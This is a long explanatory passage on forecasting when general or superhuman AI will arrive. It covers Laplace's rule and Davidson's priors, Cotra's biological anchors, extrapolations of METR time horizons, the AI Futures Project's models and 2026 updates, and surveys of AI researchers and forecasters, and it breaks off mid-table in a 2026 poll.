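In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. His own example was the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. For true AI, which by most definitions has never happened, the rule works like this:

1. Assume that every year has the same chance of success, p, but that nobody knows what p is.
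2. Before the first attempt, treat all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
3. Each year of failure makes the high values less plausible. After n such years, the chance of failing again next year is (n + 1) / (n + 2).
4. Multiply the chances of failure for the next m years. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). The chance of success at some point in those years is therefore m / (n + m + 1).

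If the search began with the Dartmouth summer project of 1956, n is now 70. The chance of success is then 30/101, or about 30%, within 30 years and 10/81, or about 12%, within ten years.

The rule works badly at the start of a project. In 1956, with n at 0, it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to correct this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). A prior is a probability someone holds before looking at the evidence. Davidson called his "semi-informative" because he used general knowledge about research but deliberately ignored how close AI seemed to success.

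He compared AI with other cases, such as famous mathematical conjectures and technologies that transformed work, and settled on a first-year chance of success of about 1 in 300. If that chance is 1/k, Laplace's formula becomes m / (n + m + k − 1). Setting k to 2 gives the original rule, while setting it to 300 lowers the chance of true AI in the next 30 years from 30% to 30/399, or 7.5%.

The result also depends on when the search began, which is a matter of opinion:

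| Starting year | Reason to start there | Next 30 years, Laplace | Next 30 years, first-year chance of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1651 | Thomas Hobbes describes reasoning as calculation | 7% | 4% |
| 1956 | Dartmouth summer project | 30% | 7.5% |
| 2012 | A neural network succeeds on ImageNet | 67% | 9% |

Laplace's rule can therefore give almost any answer, depending on the starting year chosen. Davidson's version depends much less on that choice, because its formula adds 299 to the years of failure, so a different starting year changes the total by a smaller proportion.

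Davidson also questioned whether to count years, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. One of his alternatives counts each 1% increase in the total research done so far. If that total doubles every seven years, it grows by 1% about 70 times in that period, so the field gets about ten chances a year to develop AGI instead of one. When he counted only years from 1956, he estimated about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. After he also considered research effort and computing power, his central estimate was 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%.

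These figures are most useful as a reply to someone who thinks the chance is practically zero. Even a person who knew only how long people had worked on AI would have reason to give it a chance of several per cent within a generation. But the method can't show that true AI is inevitable, because its estimate rises towards 100% for any project as the forecast period gets longer. Alchemists tried for over a thousand years to turn lead into gold by chemical means, which is impossible, yet Laplace's rule would have given them about a 3% chance of success in the following 30 years.

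### How much computing a mind might need

Forecasts based on computing power use more evidence. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews their history. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg expected it in the late 2020s. All three based their forecasts on when a computer would perform as many operations per second as a brain.

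In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to *train* a machine that could match a brain. She called her estimates biological anchors. The lowest, about 10²⁴ operations, was the computation a brain does while a person grows up and learns a profession, assuming about 10¹⁵ operations a second for about a billion seconds (32 years). The highest, about 10⁴¹ operations, was her estimate of the computation done by all the nervous systems that lived during the evolution leading to humans. She gave most weight to figures in between, which were based on the computing needed to train artificial neural networks about as powerful as a brain.

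She then estimated when somebody could afford such a training run. The date depends on how much developers will spend, how many operations a dollar buys, and how efficiently algorithms use each operation. Multiplying the three gives the "effective compute" of a training run.

A calculation with round numbers shows how this produces a date. Suppose true AI needs 10³⁵ operations with the algorithms of 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3, one of the largest models of that year, took about 3 × 10²³, so the gap is about 38 doublings. If the operations per dollar and the efficiency of algorithms each double every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years, effective compute doubles 1.3 times a year and would close the gap in about 29 years, in 2049. Cotra's median was 2050, though her exact inputs were different.

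Small changes in the growth rates can greatly change the forecast over such a long period. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. The writer Scott Alexander later concluded that the true figure had been about 200%, so efficiency tripled every year. With that change alone, the gap in the example closes in about 15 years, in 2035.

Later models included the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI. When the AI Futures Project entered newer data on computing and algorithms, the model gave the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings.

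The link between biology and computers is still the least secure part of this method. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and nobody has a good way to decide which is closer to the truth. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the lifetime anchor, yet it did not match a human professional. This may be because a brain starts life with useful structure that a computer has to learn, or because it learns more from each experience.

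In 2022 Cotra moved her original median forecast from 2050 to 2040. In November 2026 she wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings at Anthropic implied superintelligence within a year. Unlike the two earlier dates, this was not a median forecast but a description of what would follow if the acceleration compounds. It was based on the measured pace of research rather than the size of a brain.

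### From a working week to a working year

The simplest way to use recent measurements is to extend METR's time horizon. Faisal gives the newest figure as about a working week, or 40 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long, and log₂ 50 is about 5.6. The horizon therefore has to double 5.6 times:

| Doubling time | Time needed | 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (newest estimate) | 20 months | July 2028 |
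| 7 months (average for 2019 to 2025) | 39 to 40 months | March 2030 |

The doubling time affects the forecast dates much more than the starting point does. If the true horizon today were only 20 hours, one more doubling would be needed, making the dates 3.6 and 7 months later. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% might add about two doublings, which would give early 2029 and mid-2031.

Such extrapolations have recently been fairly accurate over short periods. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks back at a forecast made when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The older trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster allowed for some acceleration and predicted a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within a few weeks, and by November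 the horizon was near the top of the forecaster's range. According to AI Productivity, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. That now looks too high, since going from 40 hours to 100 takes almost five months at 3.6 months per doubling.

Measuring the horizon becomes harder as it grows. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated how long the others would take. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. At the newest doubling time, that equals only about a month of progress, but METR warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices.

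Extending METR's trend in a straight line gives a 2,000-hour horizon, about a working year, in July 2028, but what that horizon would mean is less clear. METR mostly uses tasks whose results a computer can check, and few people spend a year on one such task without anyone changing the instructions. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon for real research is already far shorter than the one on METR's chart. The straight line is therefore a reasonable forecast for well-specified technical work, but it is a forecast of true AI only if judgement improves at the same pace.

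### A curve that reaches infinity

A straight-line extrapolation on METR's chart assumes a constant doubling time. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In part of the forecast behind it, each doubling could take 10% less time than the one before.

The group expected some such curve because, if AI systems eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, their horizon on METR's scale must at some point become infinite, and steady doubling never gets there. But a physicist who writes under the name titotal argued in a June 2025 critique that this reasoning doesn't support the particular curve, since it gives no basis for the 10% figure or for expecting horizons to shoot upwards in 2027 rather than 2060.

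The choice has surprisingly large consequences. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months.

An AI system on this curve would complete tasks of any length by November 2029, whatever its horizon is today. A system that starts with a 40-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours in about 16 months, and one that starts with a one-second horizon would take only about 33 months. Titotal showed that the original model had the same defect and gave early dates even with absurdly short starting horizons, so the measurements meant to support the forecast had little effect on it. He also found that the curve did not fit the history of METR's data well.

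This is a strong criticism of the 2025 model, but it doesn't refute the idea that progress will accelerate. It is also much less damaging to forecasts that assume a constant doubling time, such as the one for July 2028. The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new version still allows an accelerating trend, but users can also choose one that stays steady or slows down.

### How the AI Futures Model works

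The newer model has three stages:

1. **Coding.** An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The original version estimated when one would arrive by extending METR's trend to a horizon that seemed long enough, with adjustments for slower growth in computing, staff and data, and for the help that AI gives to research.
2. **Research taste.** This means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, at which point a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
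3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI now does all the research on AI software. Depending on the settings, superintelligence follows within months, or progress fades until the company obtains more computers.

The group runs the model many times with different input values, which gives a range of dates. It acknowledges that data support only some of these values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its members also adjust the results. In December 2025, with Eli Lifland's settings, the model's median date for an automated coder was late 2030, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

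The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved its dates about a year and a half earlier, partly because METR's time horizon was doubling faster than the group had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. At 3.6 months per doubling, that change alone makes the date almost six months earlier.

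By August the group was dissatisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knew which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would do. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that uplift *minus one* doubles at a steady rate. If it doubles every D months, the wait for an automated coder is

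D × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the amount of uplift above 1. The wait for an automated coder is then 5 × log₂(19/1), or 21 months, which gives May 2028. But the current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study had found values from 1.04 to 1.2, which were probably too low, so Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as a rough lower bound. Starting from 1.04 would delay the automated coder until spring 2030. The doubling time came largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them.

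A third method used the leading AI company's revenue to estimate how capable its systems were. Revenue trends can also mislead. In December 2025 the group had noted that AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and that if this kept growing about fourfold annually, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the world economy's annual output, around the end of 2031. The group called this extrapolation somewhat silly but gave it some weight.

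All three methods gave similar dates in August, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement may mean less than it seems to, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their own forecasts for an automated coder still differed widely:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
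|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All these dates are conditional on companies developing AI as fast as the technology allows, so a government could slow AI down without proving any of the forecasts wrong. The group made this condition explicit in August because its earlier documents had been unclear.

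### The November 2026 update

The group changed its forecasts again five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They define this as AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such AI would meet most definitions of AGI, but not Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI, which includes physical work.

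METR's report was the largest influence. It estimated that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, and the group inferred from this that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

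| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Steady growth in AI's research taste at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up gained from each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

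The first of these dates comes from discarding nearly all the simulations. If fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's runs contain such a speed-up, the remaining runs are extreme in other ways too, and most of them end quickly. The date is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because progress then accelerates less steeply than in most of them.

Several of the methods also depend on information from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. Anthropic's employees reported a 12-fold gain in productivity in October, double their figure of a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Extending that trend gives an early date, but METR distrusted the polls that produced the figures.

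When a forecaster sees something to which she gave a 4% chance, the forecast may have been wrong, the observation may be wrong, or something unlikely may really have happened. Suppose METR would report a large speed-up 80% of the time if there were one, and 10% of the time if there were not. Someone who fully trusted the 4% should then raise it only to

(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%.

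The 80% and 10% are invented, but they illustrate how a confident forecast can survive one surprising report. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model had been wrong. That is defensible, since so much of the model rested on guesswork, and they say other evidence also influenced them. But they could not establish where the model had gone wrong, and forecasters who don't know why a model failed have less reason to trust it after adjusting it.

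The speed-up may also be smaller than 1.7. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3. That would not be surprising, since according to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. METR also had better evidence, which Anthropic redacted, but METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

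Other people who expect rapid progress were more cautious than the AI Futures Project. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter TheZvi, agreed with the direction of change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without an attempt to slow AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if none existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even in that community, most people still think the most extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

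Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months. Between April and December 2025, the group had moved its date for full automation of coding three to five years later because of better modelling. Forecasts that change this much in a few months are better evidence that such AI could arrive early than that it will arrive in a particular year.

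### Can computing power keep growing?

All the recent trends depend on companies using far more computing power each year. The AI Futures Project accepts that this growth could soon slow as companies run into limits on chip production, energy and investment. If a leading training run cost $1 billion in 2026 and the cost tripled every year, it would reach $81 billion in 2030 and about $2.2 trillion in 2033, roughly 2% of the world's annual output. Investors might pay $81 billion if AI were earning enough, but it is hard to imagine them paying $2.2 trillion unless AI had already transformed the economy.

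The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth from reinforcement learning is closer to its end. Much of the recent improvement came from this method, which used only a small part of the computing in a training run when companies began to expand it. If that part is 1%, making it ten times larger increases the total by only 9%. Another tenfold increase roughly doubles the original total, and a third makes the whole run about 11 times as large as it was at the start. Later gains therefore require far more additional computing than the early ones did, and Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

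*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, also predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizeable share of computing, but still forecast AGI in about three years. In METR's newest measurements, the doubling time has fallen slightly, to 3.6 months. This is evidence against a slowdown in 2026, but Ord's forecast concerns later years.

A slowdown would also have to be severe to push the forecast dates back by decades. If slower growth in computing lengthened the doubling time from 3.6 to 7.2 months, a 2,000-hour horizon would arrive in 2030 instead of 2028. It would be delayed until the 2040s only if the doubling time rose to about 28 months or progress stopped for some other reason.

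### Does AI research feed on itself?

Better algorithms could make up for slower growth in computing, especially if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each system speeds up the development of the next. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR considered other causes for Anthropic's acceleration, such as hiring, new data or a single research breakthrough. These could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted.

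When AI does the research that improves AI, progress could explode or slow down, depending on whether each doubling of capability takes less or more time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 27 months. If each later one instead takes 25% longer than the one before, because good ideas become harder to find more quickly than AI gets better at finding them, ten doublings take more than 16 years.

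Experiments most likely explain the slower result. A project might need one week of programming and three weeks of computer time. If AI does the programming ten times faster, the project takes 3.1 weeks instead of four, which is only 1.3 times as fast. Even if the programming were instant, the project would still take three weeks. Cotra's estimate that researchers' effective labour has risen about tenfold assumes that labour can replace computing more easily than in this example. She compares the change to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes outside. That is worth more than hiring nine colleagues, who would have to coordinate, but it does not make the computers run faster.

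Research taste offers a way around this limit because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them, which is why the AI Futures Model gives it so much importance. In the typical run that survives the November filter, AI already matched the company's median researcher in taste by September 2026. The direct evidence is mixed. In August the group cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 equalled human experts on verifiable research decisions. But METR's newer tests found models weak at designing evaluations, and OpenAI's specialists still trust their own sense of direction more than the AI's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that one of them told the company he was not at all sure this advantage would last.

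The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a smaller experiment that measured how well AI does when it has to pay for its own computing. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible. They had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human work, and gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to do better. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while two older models achieved nothing beyond random variation. The best model was better value than people on budgets up to about $3,300, but people were cheaper above that. The contest's organiser thought that about 70% of the AI ideas were usable but that many were not very original.

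The cost of human labor in this test is very uncertain, and Anthropic's unreleased models are more capable than the ones METR used. But AI was good value for small improvements and poor value for large ones, as one would expect if taste were still the main limit.

Measurements in 2027 should help distinguish the two possibilities. If AI is speeding up its own development, Anthropic's rate of progress should rise to well over twice its old level without a matching increase in computers. If experiments limit progress, the rate should stay near its present level or fall, even if employees keep reporting that AI makes them increasingly productive.

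## What surveys of AI researchers and forecasters show

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are based on the judgement of a few people. Surveys gather the views of hundreds or thousands of researchers, most of whom do not forecast AI for a living, and some surveys let them answer "never". But the results depend heavily on who replies and how the organisers word the questions.

### The survey of 2012 and 2013

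Müller and Bostrom are often cited for the year 2040, their median for an even chance of HLMI. Their survey was really four small ones. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses, counting anyone who belonged to two groups in both. The last three columns give each group's median year for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI:

| Group | Responses | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
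|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

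The overall figure of 2040 depends heavily on participants in the AGI conferences, who gave 42% of the responses. People who attend such conferences usually believe that researchers should aim directly at general intelligence, so unsurprisingly they expected it sooner. The median in each of the other three groups was between 2048 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, which probably explains why participants replied much more often than people who had never heard of the two researchers.

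The most-cited authors gave a date for an even chance that was ten years later than the AGI group's, but their date for a 90% chance was only five years later. With 29 responses, a few different answers could have moved either date.

### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run a larger survey four times. It invites researchers who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, using two conferences in 2016 and 2022 and six conferences and journals since then. The dates are the years in which the combined forecast reaches 50%:

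| Round | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, then removed people it had invited by mistake. (Portfolio gives the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059. AI Impacts first reported that year and later changed it to 2060 after small corrections to its code and data.)

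The expected date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The larger sample does not explain the change, because Grace and colleagues found that authors from the newly added conferences and journals held similar opinions to the others.

Forecasts for particular skills changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both included 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and translating speech. On average, the expected dates moved one year earlier, and for 11 tasks they moved later. Part of the 13-year change may therefore reflect a change in general mood about AI rather than new beliefs about what machines will be able to do.

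The 2042 figure was already 21 months old when AI Impacts published it, and the respondents had not seen the models of 2025 and 2026 or METR's study of Anthropic. The date has moved earlier in every round, and people who can foresee that their next forecast will give an earlier date should revise their current one now. These are reasons to suspect that a new survey would give an earlier year, but they do not show how much earlier.

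### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, averages the distributions, and takes its dates from the result. In a gamma distribution, the likelihood of arrival t years from now is proportional to tᵏ⁻¹e^(−t/θ), where k controls the shape of the curve and θ controls how many years it spreads over. If someone gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 67, a curve with k = 1 and θ = 29 fits almost exactly, and the chance of arrival within t years is 1 − e^(−t/29).

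A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three points. For example, a curve fitted to answers of 3, 20 and 200 years would miss at least one of them.

Averaging can also produce a date that most respondents would reject. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95%, 30% and 25%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2040, although two of the three think HLMI will probably not have arrived by then. The median for 2040 is 30%, so using each year's median instead would give the group a later date.

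AI Impacts also had to combine two sets of answers. In 2023, the answers of people who were given probabilities implied a date of 2040 for HLMI, while those of people who were given years implied 2057. Grace and colleagues did not know which version of the question was more accurate, so they weighted both equally. Different weights could have put the published date almost anywhere between 2040 and 2057.

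The dates for full automation depend even more on the method. Respondents who were given years usually had to estimate the chances within 10, 20 and 50 years, but the 2023 survey's date for full automation, 2116, was 93 years away. A respondent who gave it a 30% chance within 50 years had given no estimate for later decades, so the estimates for those decades came from the fitted curve.

### Why full automation comes 56 years after HLMI

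The 2024 respondents put HLMI in 2042 and full automation of labour in 2098, 56 years later. The two dates should be about the same, because in this survey HLMI covers every task, full automation covers every occupation, and occupations are made up of tasks. One unusual sample can't explain the gap, since it was also 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts for HLMI and full automation differ so much, but they suggest several explanations. One is that only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This can explain only a small part of the gap. In 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which suggests roughly 30% by 2037. They gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037. For disruption alone to reduce 30% to 10%, respondents would have to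 expect a two-in-three chance that some disaster would derail AI research within 14 years.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also named an existing job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just pictured a surgeon at work may find it harder to believe that machines will soon do everything. In 2023 the jobs they named most often were in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, against 56 for doctors, nurses and similar occupations. Programming and mathematics are now among the things AI does best, so the respondents may have understood the difficulties of their own work better than those of other people's.

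Respondents may also have read the two questions differently. "Occupation" might bring physical work to mind, while "task" might suggest something a person does at a desk. Others may have estimated when machines would be adopted rather than when they would be feasible, despite instructions not to. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake themselves when they write that full automation in this survey requires "economic deployment" as well as capability.

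The choice of explanation affects which date deserves more trust:

- If "occupation" brought physical work to mind, 2042 is closer to a forecast for intellectual work and 2098 to a forecast that includes robots.
- If respondents were thinking about adoption, 2098 says little about what machines will be able to do, and 2042 is the better guide.
- If thinking about particular jobs made people more careful, 2042 may be too early.

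AI Impacts could test the last explanation by asking some respondents about the same jobs before asking them when they expect HLMI. Until someone does this, neither year reliably shows what researchers believe.

The answers about mathematics contain another inconsistency. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve famous open problems such as the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problems. That is three years after they expected HLMI, which by definition includes every task that mathematicians do.

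Researchers' answers about their own fields point to an earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked them how far their area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. Someone who thought it had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another 15 at the same speed. The median answer implied 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. But machines could reach human level in most areas of AI long before the hardest one.

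The forecast about mathematics may already be out of date. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written with Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the proof contains more than 17 million lines of Lean, and that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had completed a series of independent technical checks by 27 November. The proof passed all the main checks. The Clay Institute has not yet recognised it, and mathematicians still have to understand it.

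VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce the proof, while human researchers set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. A machine working alone might therefore still fail the survey's test. Even so, if researchers in 2023 thought such problems would take 27 years, they would hardly have expected a result like this within three.

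### Who replies and who does not

About nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 did not reply, which would skew the results if their expectations differ from those of the people who did. Respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2042. If non-respondents would have given it 30%, the average for everyone invited would be 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 30, or 32%, and the average would reach 50% later than 2042. If they would have given it 60%, the average would be 59%. The response rate has fallen in every round, so the risk of this bias has grown.

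Katja Grace, who leads the survey series, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the methodology is. In 2023, she and her colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents and found that most groups responded at similar rates. The comparison is reassuring about characteristics the researchers could look up, such as where somebody works, but it cannot rule out that people with strong opinions about AI's future are more willing to answer a survey about it.

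The make-up of the sample can change a survey's result. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. Nobody has explained this difference, but a survey with more of these respondents would have produced an earlier date, even if no one had changed their mind.

The most obvious gap in the sample is researchers at the companies that build the leading models. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks they are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. Including them might not change the average much. If they should make up 10% of the sample, are completely absent now, and would put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 80%, adding them would raise the average for that year only from 50% to 53%.

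Researchers at leading AI companies are worth asking because they know about models the public has not seen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with researchers, some of them at these companies. Participants generally described AI taking over AI research in stages, first speeding up programming, then handling parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally running whole projects. All but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence. Despite their better access to the technology, they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast.

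### A panel of experts and a forecasting website

The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same panel of experts new questions every few weeks or months. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions. In April and May 2026, it asked about AGI, using a demanding definition: AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

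In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance would reach 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), some years after 2050. AI Impacts' figure of 2042 is not conditional in this way, so the two surveys differ by more than the eight years between their headline dates. However, AI Impacts' method cannot represent the possibility that HLMI never arrives.

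The institute's panel gave a later date than AI Impacts' respondents, which is surprising because it answered more than a year after them and used a definition that leaves out physical work. The panel includes people outside technical AI research, who may be more cautious. The wording may also have made the date somewhat later, because the question was about when most panelists would agree that AGI existed. That could be years after AGI arrived, particularly if each panelist had a different idea of what a top professional can do.

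Superforecasters also expected slightly faster measurable progress than the experts did. The institute asked when an AI model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success on METR's benchmark. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups expected the 80% horizon, the length of task a model can complete with 80% success, to be between 3 and 4 hours at the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours in April. If the 80% horizon is still about an eighth of the 50% horizon, as it was in April, METR's November results imply an 80% horizon of about five hours.

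Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and make forecasts. On 26 July 2026, its combined forecast was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. The later date is for a system that can pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming.

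Sarma and colleagues report that estimates of this type have fallen from about 50 years ahead to about five, even for definitions that include robotics. Concrete criteria make it clear whether a forecast was right, but they also narrow the target, because a system could build the model car and pass the other tests but still be unable to run a shop. Forecasters also choose to take part, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to visit a page about it. The October 2032 date is a useful sign of how far opinion has moved, but it is not directly comparable with AI Impacts' date of 2042.

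### Do researchers think present methods are enough?

A March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) included a survey of 475 researchers, according to HackSignal's *AI Researchers Challenge Industry's Compute-Heavy Path to AGI*. The Decoder reports that 76% thought scaling up existing approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. More than 60% believed that any system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning it would work largely with explicit rules and logic.

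The AAAI asked about one method, not about when AGI would arrive, though newspapers often presented the answers as evidence that it was far away. A researcher might think both that bigger language models will never be enough and that somebody will find the missing idea next year. Since the survey, companies have also done more than make their models bigger. Inc. Russia attributes the recent results in mathematics to combining language models with software that checks their logic. Such software is symbolic, so people who believed in scaling and those who wanted more logic can both claim some credit.

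A more recent poll asked about both methods and dates. Between 1 and 9 October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the definition: AGI can carry out a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks for which it had no training. These were the main answers:

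| When will AGI arrive? | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% | 23 |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 25 |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 20 |
| It is not achievable | 3.9% | 4 |

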